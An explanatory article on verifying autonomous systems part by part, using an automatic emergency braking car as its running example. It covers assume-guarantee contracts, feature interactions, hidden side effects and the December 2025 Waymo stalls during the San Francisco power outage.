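# Verifying complex autonomous systems part by part, and finding their hidden side effects

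## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system, and what is a hidden side effect?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without continuous human control, such as a robotaxi, a delivery drone or a software agent that works through tasks on a computer. Verifying such a system means checking it against a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers do this by mathematical proof, testing, or both. Because these systems have many parts, engineers often check the parts first and then try to derive a claim about the whole. Parts that each pass their own checks can still behave badly together, and a system can finish its task while causing harm that nobody thought to check for.

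### The running example: automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver. It is a small autonomous system, but it includes sensors, a perception component, a controller, and brakes, and it operates on a road with other traffic.

These parts form a cycle, described here in the notation of *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). The sensors produce a raw reading r, such as a camera image. The perception component p uses it to estimate the state of the world, y = p(r). In the braking car, y is the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. The controller g computes a command from the estimate, u = g(y), and the brakes carry it out. The car slows, which changes the gap and therefore the next reading. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Errors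 carry over from one pass to the next. If the perception component overestimates the gap, the car brakes late, and at the next reading it is closer and faster than it should be.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for checking such systems part by part, and uses a version of the car with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model behind it, has no guarantee. A small program takes the median of the three distances, so that one inaccurate reading cannot by itself move the estimate outside the range of the other two.

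The controller works from that estimate. In the braking system of *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), it can choose no braking, light braking or maximum braking. The choice depends partly on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle 30 metres away at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. If the perception component misses the obstacle, the controller does not brake, however close the obstacle is.

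Each of these pieces is a component, a part of a system with defined inputs and outputs. Vin and colleagues sort these into inputs from other components, outputs to other components, sensor values from the environment, and actions on the environment. Components can nest. The three sensors and the median filter make up the perception component, and the complete braking system is itself a component of the car. The road, the weather and the other drivers belong to the environment, which engineers do not design and can only describe.

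### Specifications

A specification is a precise statement of what a component or a system must and must not do. "Brake safely" does not qualify, because two engineers could watch the same stop and disagree on whether it was safe. Vin and colleagues write the rule for the last stage of their controller as a formula, in essence:

always (d ≤ b + e implies throttle = −1)

Here d is the distance the perception component reports, b is a safety buffer, e is the largest error the design allows for in that distance, and −1 is the command for full braking. For the car as a whole, they imagine a different form of rule, in which a regulator requires the car to stay at least x metres from the vehicle ahead in at least y per cent of cases, and the manufacturer must show this with confidence z.

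eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a car to warn its driver and then brake so that it does not hit the vehicle ahead. The car must do this at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h when the vehicle ahead is stationary and the driver does nothing. The standard also limits braking without cause. Testers drive the car over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across trenches, and between two stationary dummy vehicles. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. The rule applies to large manufacturers from September 2029, though the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has proposed a delay to September 2031, according to FenderBender's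 *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

Verifying that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is good. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's old distinction between verification, where developers ask "Am I building the product right?", and validation, where they ask "Am I building the right product?" A braking system can satisfy every line of its specification and still be a poor product if the specification left something out.

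### What a proof covers and what a test covers

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model allows. The model is a simplified description and need not capture every detail of the implementation (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023). Verification either confirms that all possible runs of the model meet the specification or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step record of a run that breaks it. For the braking formula above, a proof covers every reported distance and speed, including combinations no tester would think to try. Vin and colleagues prove this rule for their controller in Lean 4, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof.

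But the d in the formula is the reported distance. Suppose full braking starts at 40 metres and the perception component reports 60, but the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away. The controller does not brake, the formula holds, and the car crashes. A proof about the complete car would have to include perception errors, and it would still depend on equations for tyres, brakes and asphalt. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues put it, provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in this field.

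Empirical verification is evidence from running the system, in simulation or in the world, on a sample of cases. It requires no understanding of a component's insides, so engineers can apply it to a neural network that nobody knows how to read. The result is a statement about how often the system succeeds. Suppose that n simulated runs, which the engineers draw independently from a description of traffic and weather, all end without a violation. The statistical method that Vin and colleagues use, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then gives this lower bound on the true success rate p at confidence c:

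p ≥ (1 − c)^(1/n)

With 1,000 clean runs and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, the bound is about 99.3 per cent. With 10,000 clean runs it is about 99.93 per cent, which still allows nearly seven violations in every 10,000 runs. The confidence figure means that if engineers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 99.9 per cent of the repetitions would yield a bound below the true rate. The bound also applies only to the traffic and weather in the description, so if the description contained no snow, the runs provide no evidence about how the system behaves in snow.

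Simulated runs also have a reality gap. Vin and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the simulated system and leave extending them to real roads for later work. It is uncertain how much this gap matters in practice. Luckcuck cites an encouraging result by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who found that a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But the testers already knew which bugs to recreate, so the result does not show how many they would have found in simulation without the field test.

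Track tests use the real car but cover only a narrow range of conditions. Under the eCFR standard, testers use a dry, even surface with a slope of at most 1 per cent, without rain or fog, and run in daylight the tests that involve a vehicle ahead. The braking system must operate at up to 145 km/h, but no test towards another vehicle goes above 100 km/h.

Engineers also rely on claims that they neither prove nor test themselves. In Vin and colleagues' example, the manufacturer assumes that the radar maker's accuracy figures are right, so any conclusion about the car that uses those figures depends on that assumption.

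### Checking the whole or checking the parts

The most direct way to test the braking car is to treat it as one block, running it through thousands of simulated traffic scenes and counting the collisions. This tests all the components together, so a fault in how two of them interact can show up in the count if a run triggers it. But the count applies only to the exact version tested, so it no longer holds once the manufacturer changes any component. A block test also makes no use of the radar maker's guarantee or a proof about the controller.

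Compositional verification derives a claim about a whole system from separate claims about its components. The braking car has three such claims. The perception component reports the distance to within a fixed error. The controller commands full braking whenever the reported distance falls below the danger threshold. The brakes, on that command, reduce the speed by a known amount. If the speed, threshold and error have suitable values, these claims together imply that the car does not hit the vehicle ahead. Each claim holds only under stated conditions, and engineers call a claim together with its conditions a contract.

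Advocates of part-by-part verification expect it to make proofs smaller. If each of three components can be in 1,000 different states, the whole system can be in up to a billion, while separate checks cover only 3,000. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes this argument for models of sensor noise, using several small models to ease the scaling problem that one large model creates.

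They also expect less repeated work. If the manufacturer retrains the camera's network, the evidence about the perception component is out of date, but the proof about the controller remains valid. Vin and colleagues consider this especially relevant to machine-learning components, since new training data can change them often. The work is reduced only if the retrained network still satisfies the claim on which the rest of the argument relies. If its error is now larger than e, the controller's threshold may be too low, and the argument for the whole car must be revised.

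So far, the evidence for both benefits comes from small systems. *ScenicProver* studies a simplified braking car and a simulated drone. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification* studies a one-tenth-scale racing car and a standard learning exercise with a car on a hill. Neither measures the saving on a production vehicle.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change that the system causes and that its task neither required nor permitted. Researchers usually study a narrower category, negative side effects, which Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The broader definition is useful because someone has to decide which changes are undesired, and the braking car shows that the decision is not always obvious.

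Some side effects violate a written requirement. A car that brakes hard for the steel plate in the American test has exceeded the 0.25 g limit, and the manufacturer can point to the line that it broke. Braking without cause also happens on public roads. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truckers, describes a federal investigation, open since May 2023, into certain Freightliner trucks. It concerns 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road, and in some instances the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. (Standard No. 127 itself covers only light vehicles.)

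Other side effects cause harm that no requirement mentions. A car that brakes abruptly may avoid the vehicle ahead but give the driver behind it too little time to react. In 2017 IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, reported that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had a 20 per cent higher rate of being struck from behind. A warning alone lowered that rate by 13 per cent, and a low-speed braking system without a warning lowered it by 12 per cent. These figures cover older systems, and they do not establish that abrupt braking caused the increase, though it is a plausible explanation. The increase must also be weighed against the benefit of automatic braking, which a later study of model years 2015 to 2023 found cut rear-end crashes by 49 per cent, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. Still, the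 American standard has no requirement about the vehicle behind, so a car could comply fully and carry this risk.

Many unrequested changes are harmless, such as a paper bag sliding off the passenger seat during a hard stop. If an engineer treated every such change as a fault, the car might not be allowed to brake at all. Other changes only look unrequested. For example, the radio goes quiet when the collision warning sounds because the eCFR standard requires the car to mute or lower unrelated audio during the warning.

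### What makes a side effect hidden

A side effect is hidden when neither the component tests nor the check of task success reveals it. The collision from behind is an example. The perception component passes a test that compares its reported distance to the vehicle ahead with the true distance. The controller passes because it commands full braking below the threshold, and the brakes pass because they produce the promised deceleration. The check of task success also passes, because the car did not touch the vehicle ahead. All four checks measure only the car itself or the road in front of it, so they miss the harm behind it.

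Saisubramanian and colleagues list seven properties by which side effects differ, including severity, reversibility and frequency. The property that matters most for detection is whether the side effect stops the system from completing its task. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. People noticed because the cars could not complete their trips, and the developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a car that its makers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. The car still arrives on time, and they consider side effects that don't interfere with the task typically difficult to identify at design time.

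They give several reasons why designers lack this knowledge. Side effects are hard to foresee, people use systems in different places from where their makers trained and tested them, and much depends on preferences that vary between individuals and cultures and are hard to write down. More sensors alone do not solve this. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have nothing in its model that marks a scratch as bad. Similarly, a rear camera on the test car could record a near miss behind every automatic stop, but the engineers would not learn of the near misses until they decided to count them, and deciding what to count is itself a research problem.

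Whether a side effect is hidden therefore depends on the checks in use. If testers place a second car behind the braking car and measure the gap, the risk of a rear-end collision becomes an ordinary test result. A fault that any driver would recognise can also escape a formal check. Land Line reports that drivers commenting on automatic braking for heavy trucks described false activations caused by overpass shadows and by guardrails on a curve. The American limit on false activation for cars covers only two set-ups, the steel plate and the gap between two stationary vehicles, both at 80 km/h in daylight. A car that brakes for the shadow of a bridge can therefore pass both tests and comply with the limit as written.

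## Why do interactions among components make a system so hard to verify?

When a system fails even though each of its components passed its tests, investigators generally find that the components affected each other in a way nobody expected. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, divides these unintended interactions into those that use a pathway the designers did not know about and those that involve unexpected behaviour along an intended pathway.

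Both kinds of fault can occur in the braking car. Suppose its navigation display and brake controller share a processor, and a software update makes the display slower to draw, so the controller runs a tenth of a second late. At 25 metres per second, the car travels another 2.5 metres before it brakes. The shared processor has connected the display to the brakes, although the design includes no such connection. A fault can also occur on a known pathway. In heavy spray, the perception component might report a distance of 20 metres, then 60, then 20 again. The messages arrive over the right link and in the right format, but the changing distances make the controller brake, release and brake again.

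Aircraft designers once limited unplanned interactions between the autopilot and the flight management system by running them on separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from computing. Modern aircraft run many critical functions on shared computers, so engineers rely on partitioning. Partitioning keeps each program from accessing the others' memory or taking their processor time, but it does not stop bad data from passing over a legitimate link.

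### "Most of the time" and "all the time"

Engineers routinely predict a system's behaviour from that of its components, and they are usually right. Rushby argues that this success is limited to properties that need to hold only "most of the time". People tolerate a laptop that occasionally locks up, but not one that catches fire. Predictions from components are less successful for properties that must hold "all the time", usually because of an interaction that nobody anticipated.

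Interactions make a system hard to verify partly because even a rare bad one can disprove a claim that something never happens. Suppose two components of a car interact badly on one trip in 100,000, causing the car to ignore a stationary vehicle. This hardly affects a claim that the car completes 99 per cent of its trips, but it disproves a claim that the car never ignores a stationary vehicle. Testing the components separately would not reveal the problem, because each one meets its specification even on the bad trip.

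According to Rushby, this is why regulators examine complete systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes and engines but not the components inside them, because a component that is harmless in one aircraft may interact with different components in another. Examining the complete system includes all the interactions, but there are far too many combinations to check.

### How fast the combinations grow

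A system of 20 components, each of which can be in 10 states, has 10^20 joint states. A test rig that checked a million of them every second would need more than three million years to check them all.

Testers can check small groups of components instead. Twenty components form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 joint states, so covering every pair takes 19,000 tests. There are 1,140 groups of three, each with 1,000 joint states, so covering those takes 1.14 million tests. In total, the 20 components have 2^20, or 1,048,576, subsets, and any subset of two or more could in principle have an interaction that no smaller group shows.

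These figures exaggerate the problem in some ways, because many joint states never occur and many components don't influence each other. But ten states is very few for a real component, since a distance or a speed can take any value in a range. The count also leaves out order and timing, and the order in which two functions run can determine whether they cause harm.

### Functions that run across components

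Engineers usually divide a system into parts, but many functions span more than one. Encryption in an email system, for example, needs code both where a message is sent and where it is received. Programmers call such a function cross-cutting because it crosses the boundaries between parts. When one function changes the behaviour of another, they call it a feature interaction.

Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2002), in *Verifying Cross-Cutting Features as Open Systems*, studied an email application that Robert Hall of AT&T Labs had designed to investigate how features interfere with each other. Its eight features include encryption, forwarding, digital signatures and anonymous remailing. Li and colleagues describe the basic system as a set of state machines M₁ to Mₖ. A state machine lists the states a program can be in and the steps from one to the next. A feature is a matching set E₁ to Eₖ.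 Adding the feature connects each Eᵢ to its Mᵢ, so one new feature can change several machines at once.

Once a message has been encrypted, the application must never send it over the network in readable form. The encryption feature meets this requirement, and forwarding does not affect encryption. But if the recipient's system decrypts a message and then forwards it, the message goes out unencrypted. Similarly, anonymous remailing removes the sender's name, but a signature made with the sender's personal key still reveals who wrote the message.

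Checking forwarding by itself does not easily reveal the leak. The requirement refers to whether a message is encrypted, but the description of the forwarding feature doesn't include that fact. The omission is intentional, because features are kept separate so that forwarding can be designed without considering encryption. An ordinary model checker, a program that searches every state of a model for a violation, requires each fact to be true or false, so it can reach a wrong conclusion when a fact is missing. Li and colleagues add a third value, "unknown", so that the checker doesn't have to treat a missing fact as true or false.

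Methods for checking parts separately often assume that joining two components gives neither any new behaviour. Cross-cutting features break this assumption because they insert new steps into existing machines. Li and colleagues therefore record which facts must hold at the points where a feature connects to the rest of the system. When someone adds another feature, the checker tests whether it preserves those facts, without analysing the whole system again.

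Li and colleagues tried to reproduce ten feature interactions that Hall had found through simulation with a lot of human effort. Their tool found all ten, while their earlier method, which treated features as closed systems, had found only three. The result shows that a part-by-part check can catch cross-cutting interactions, but these ten were already known, and each violated a written requirement. Li and colleagues do not address where such requirements come from. If nobody had written that encrypted messages must stay encrypted, for example, the tool would have had nothing to check the forwarded message against.

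### Entanglement in machine-learning systems

The email features at least had boundaries that an engineer could draw. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning weakens such boundaries, so that "changing anything changes everything". Training determines how much weight a model gives each of its inputs. If engineers change one input and retrain the model, the weights on all the others may shift. Changing the training data or the settings of the learning process can also shift the weights.

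Sculley and colleagues also warned that improving one model can make a group of models worse if its remaining errors become more like those of the others. In the example of the braking car with three distance sensors, suppose the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, but the radar wrongly reports 60. The laser reports 20 and the camera 25, so the median is 25 and the car brakes in time. The engineers then retrain the camera's network, using radar readings as the correct answers. The camera's average error falls, but it also learns the radar's mistakes. In the same scene it now reports 58, which becomes the median. The median no longer protects the car from the radar's error, even though the camera does better on its own test.

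The paper reports engineering experience and does not measure how often such changes cause harm. Its slogan is also too strong for a system in which engineers freeze a model and limit what it can affect. Even so, the paper gives reason to doubt that replacing one component leaves the evidence about the others intact, as advocates of part-by-part verification hope. After retraining, engineers have to check whether the new network's errors are small and whether they are still independent of the radar's.

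### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, later gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent at least some time operating in the affected area.

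Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer. The assistant sends advice but does not drive the car, which then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published days after the outage.

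Signals were dark from about noon, and by Waymo's account its cars again had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above the usual level. The staff fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. Over the whole day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

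Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. The company points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it does not measure how many cars blocked a junction. The total also counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing, refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" that stalled.

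The delays affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another fully blocked a street near a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency warns that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and that its staff probably undercounted incidents because they had more urgent work.

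The city's records also complicate Waymo's timeline. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge, and had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. The most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Clearing several hundred cars from jammed streets takes much longer than stopping new rides.

Accounts of the cause differ. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports such a loss as fact. In its own accounts, Waymo mentions only the surge and the backlog. The cause matters for verification because engineers can simulate a lost connection by switching off the radio in one car, but they cannot reproduce a backlog with only one car.

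California's two robotaxi regulators, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles, both said they were looking into the incident, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Most of the public information about the cause still comes from Waymo. The Department of Motor Vehicles has since adopted rules it was already working on before the outage. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, the rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The rules also set standards for remote staff.

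The CPUC has moved more slowly on this point. Its proposed decision of September 2026 (CPUC, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026) covers exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles but has no section on stalled fleets, though the proceeding remains open. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards in July after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The fleet has kept growing in the meantime, and a month after the mayor's request Waymo received approval to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

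### The test that every car would have passed

Suppose testers study one car at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The car stops, lets the others go and crosses. In some runs it first asks for confirmation, and an assistant answers within seconds. After 7,000 runs without a failure, the testers can claim, by the formula in the previous section, with 99.9 per cent confidence that the car succeeds in at least 99.9 per cent of such runs. The claim is correct for the test conditions, but these include an assistant who is free to answer, so the test provides no evidence about an evening when hundreds of cars ask at once.

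A little arithmetic shows what the test leaves out. Let N be the number of cars, r the number of requests each car makes per hour, t the time in hours that a request takes, and c the number of assistants. The staff keep up only if

N × r × t ≤ c

CBS News reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Waymo has not published r or t for that evening, so suppose that each car makes six requests an hour and each request takes two minutes. Each car then needs a fifth of one assistant's time. Two hundred cars need 40 assistants, well under the 70 on duty. Five hundred cars, each behaving exactly as before, need 100. They send 50 requests a minute while 70 assistants can answer 35, so at first the queue grows by 15 cars a minute.

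In Rushby's terms, the channel between a car and the assistants was a known pathway, and the volume of requests on it was the unanticipated behaviour. The queue also connected the cars to one another, since each request delayed the answers to those behind it, and a diagram of a single car would not show that connection. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis on the road, so someone had to free particular cars before others could move. He suggests that this is hard to do if the company treats each car as independent.

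The surge also affected the means of recovery. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the city hearing that the surge had delayed answers on the hotline for first responders. A test of the hotline on a quiet afternoon would not have revealed this problem.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's remedies fit this reading. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. To check these remedies before the next outage, engineers would have to simulate a large fleet together with a limited number of assistants, or hold a drill with real staff.

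### Does safety belong to the system?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that such accidents should not surprise anyone. She considers safety a property of the whole system rather than of its individual components. Examining a valve alone can't show whether it is safe, because that depends on the plant around it. A valve can be reliable, opening on command every time, and still be unsafe because it opens when it should be closed.

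One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for legs of that kind. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended. Leveson concludes that engineers must start from the dangerous states of the whole system and work out what each part has to do to prevent them, because evidence that each part is reliable isn't enough to show that the system is safe.

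Supporters of part-by-part verification can accept most of this. Rushby himself writes that most notions of safety "emerge from the interactions of many" components. They reply that a contract can include the conditions that the rest of the system must provide. Waymo's remote staff, for example, could have had a contract to answer each request within s seconds, provided that no more than k requests arrive per minute. A car's contract would then be to clear a junction within a set time, provided that an answer comes within s seconds. The two contracts fit together only if the whole fleet never sends more than k requests per minute. That condition is about the system, and engineers can write it down and check it each time the fleet grows.

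The reply works only if someone thinks of the condition, which can be hard even in a very small design. Rushby shows this with a self-checking pair, a common protection against hardware faults. Two identical processors receive the same input and perform the same calculation, and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. The obvious weakness is that both processors might fail in the same way. To find others, he used a model checker to look for any case in which the pair delivers a wrong result without raising an alarm. Whenever it found one, he added an assumption that excluded the case and ran the search again, ending up with four assumptions.

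One of them concerns a case in which both processors work perfectly. In the braking car, suppose the true gap is 30 metres and each processor should command full braking below 40. A faulty connection delivers 50 to one processor and 60 to the other. Both correctly calculate that no braking is needed, the checker receives two identical answers, and the car does not brake. Once engineers know about this case, they can remove it by having each processor send its input to the checker along with its result. Rushby adds that a common shortcut would have concealed the problem, because analysts often replace the real calculation with a simple one such as x + 1, which never gives the same result for two different inputs.

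His search succeeded because he had defined a correct result and included the faulty connection in the model. He assumed the checker was perfect, so the search could not find a fault in it. Similarly, a search cannot find the limit k if the model has only one robotaxi and an assistant who always answers promptly.

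## How can a proof about the whole be built from proofs about the parts?

Engineers can join separate proofs about components if each proof states what its component needs from the rest of the system. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Amir Pnueli, a pioneer of proofs about running programs. For two components M₁ and M₂, the basic rule is:

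1. M₁ guarantees q, whatever its surroundings do.
2. M₂ guarantees p as long as q holds.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee p.

In the braking car, M₁ might be the perception component and M₂ the rest of the car. Then q is the claim that the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true gap, and p is the claim that the car does not hit the vehicle ahead. To prove the second line, an engineer needs to know the 2-metre figure but not how the camera works.

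### The contract as a pair

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, which introduces a tool for calculating with contracts, define both as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of the system's variables, such as every distance, speed and command while the car approaches a parked van. A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and G contains those in which the component delivers what it promises. The component M is itself the set of behaviours it can show. It fulfils the contract if

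M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

In words, every behaviour of M either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. A perception component that assumes dry weather therefore fulfils its contract even if it reports random distances in a snowstorm. Something outside the component has to ensure that the car does not rely on it in snow.

### Three contracts for the braking car

Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at no more than 20 metres per second. The following figures are invented but plausible for a car on a dry road.

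| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The vehicle ahead is at least 1.5 m wide, and there is no rain or snow | Every 0.1 s, it reports a distance within 2 m of the true gap |
| Controller | A distance arrives every 0.1 s | It commands full braking at the first report of 35 m or less, and holds the command until the car stops |
| Brakes | The command is held, the road is dry, and the speed is at most 20 m/s | The car stops within 30 m of the command |

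The brakes' stopping distance of 30 metres is based on a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 20 metres per second in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes take effect adds 4 metres, for a total of 29, rounded up to 30 in the contract.

The proof starts from the last report that does not trigger braking. That report was above 35 metres, so the true gap was above 33. By the next report, the car has travelled at most 2 metres, so the gap is still above 31 when the controller commands full braking. The car stops within 30 metres, which leaves a gap of more than

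35 − 2 − 2 − 30 = 1 metre

If no report triggers braking, the gap never falls to 31 metres. The first report must also be above 35 metres for the argument to hold, so the contract for the whole car includes the assumption that the vehicle ahead comes into view at 40 metres or more.

When the engineers join the contracts, some of the components' assumptions disappear because other components meet them. The perception component supplies the reports that the controller needs, and the controller holds the command that the brakes need. The remaining assumptions become assumptions of the whole car: a dry road, no rain or snow, a speed of at most 20 metres per second, and a stationary vehicle of sufficient width. The reported distance and the brake command do not appear in the final contract because they are internal to the car.

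### Replacing and combining contracts

If the manufacturer retrains the camera's network, the proof survives as long as the new perception contract refines the old one. A contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if it demands no more and delivers no less:

A′ ⇒ A, and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

A network that is accurate to 1 metre under the old conditions passes this test. A network that is accurate to half a metre, but only in daylight, fails because its assumption is stricter. If the error is 4 metres, the calculation above gives −1, and the proof no longer rules out a collision.

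Composition produces the contract of two joined components. Incer and colleagues use this formula for the contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′):

- Assumption: (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)
- Guarantee: (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

The guarantee requires both components to fulfil their contracts. The first part of the assumption requires both original assumptions to hold, while the other two parts cover cases in which a component violates its guarantee although its assumption held. If engineers apply the formula repeatedly, the result soon becomes too long to read, and it still mentions internal variables such as the reported distance. Pacti removes those variables and returns a simpler contract, which may assume more or guarantee less than the exact one. This contract still holds for the system but may be too weak to prove what the engineers want.

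Pacti can also derive the contract of a missing part from a contract for the whole and contracts for some of the parts, using an operation called the quotient. In the braking car, suppose the engineers have fixed the 35-metre threshold and the 30-metre stop, and want at least 1 metre to spare. The perception error e must then satisfy 35 − e − 2 − 30 ≥ 1, so a supplier has to keep e to at most 2 metres. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) presents this as a way to specify missing subsystems early in a design.

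Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, extended Pacti to contracts about time, with guarantees such as "always" and "again and again". Their example is also an emergency brake. A supervisor commands a speed, and the vehicle follows it to within 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle must never go so fast that it would come within 1 metre of the obstacle in the next second. At a distance of d metres, the command must therefore stay at or below d − 1.5 metres per second. Even when the command is zero, the vehicle can still move forward at 0.5 metres per second, so the contract for the whole has to assume that the obstacle is at least 1.5 metres away. Otherwise, no supervisor can meet the requirement. The model treats the obstacle's distance as an outside input and has no equation for how the vehicle's own speed changes it, which is an important simplification.

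### When two components depend on each other

The basic rule runs in one direction, from M₁ to M₂, but components in a closed loop often depend on each other. Suppose the perception component guarantees that the camera's reported distance is accurate to 2 metres as long as the brakes do not flicker on and off, because flickering rocks the car. Suppose also that the controller guarantees the brakes will not flicker as long as the reported distance is that accurate. Rushby gives a rule for such cases, which says that under certain technical conditions the two components together guarantee both accuracy and no flicker. Without those conditions, the argument would be circular.

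The conditions order the claims in time. The car must start with an accurate report and steady brakes. After that, the perception component must guarantee an accurate report at step t + 1 only if the brakes were steady at every step up to t, and the controller must guarantee steady brakes at step t + 1 only if the reports were accurate at every step up to t. Suppose something goes wrong, and let n be the first step where it does. Both assumptions held before n, so both components deliver their guarantees at n, which contradicts the claim that something goes wrong there. Therefore nothing goes wrong at any step.

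Whalen (2012) presented AGREE, a tool for checking contracts in aircraft software. Whalen explains that the assumption has to hold at every earlier step, not just the latest one, because a past violation may still prevent a component from meeting its guarantee now. In the braking car, for example, a smoothing filter may still have a wrong distance from half a second ago in its memory. AGREE can handle circular dependencies, but the user has to choose where to break the circle. The 2023 version of Pacti rejects two components if each one's assumption depends on the other's output.

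This induction works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but it fails for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, two robotaxis might face each other at a dark junction, each with the contract "I will eventually cross, assuming the other car eventually crosses". A car that waits until the other has gone fulfils this contract. If both cars are built that way, they wait forever, and neither breaks its contract because the assumption is false for both.

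The induction does not work here because there is no first bad step. At any moment, a waiting car might still cross later. Engineers can fix the design by breaking the circle, for example by having the car on the right go first without waiting for the other.

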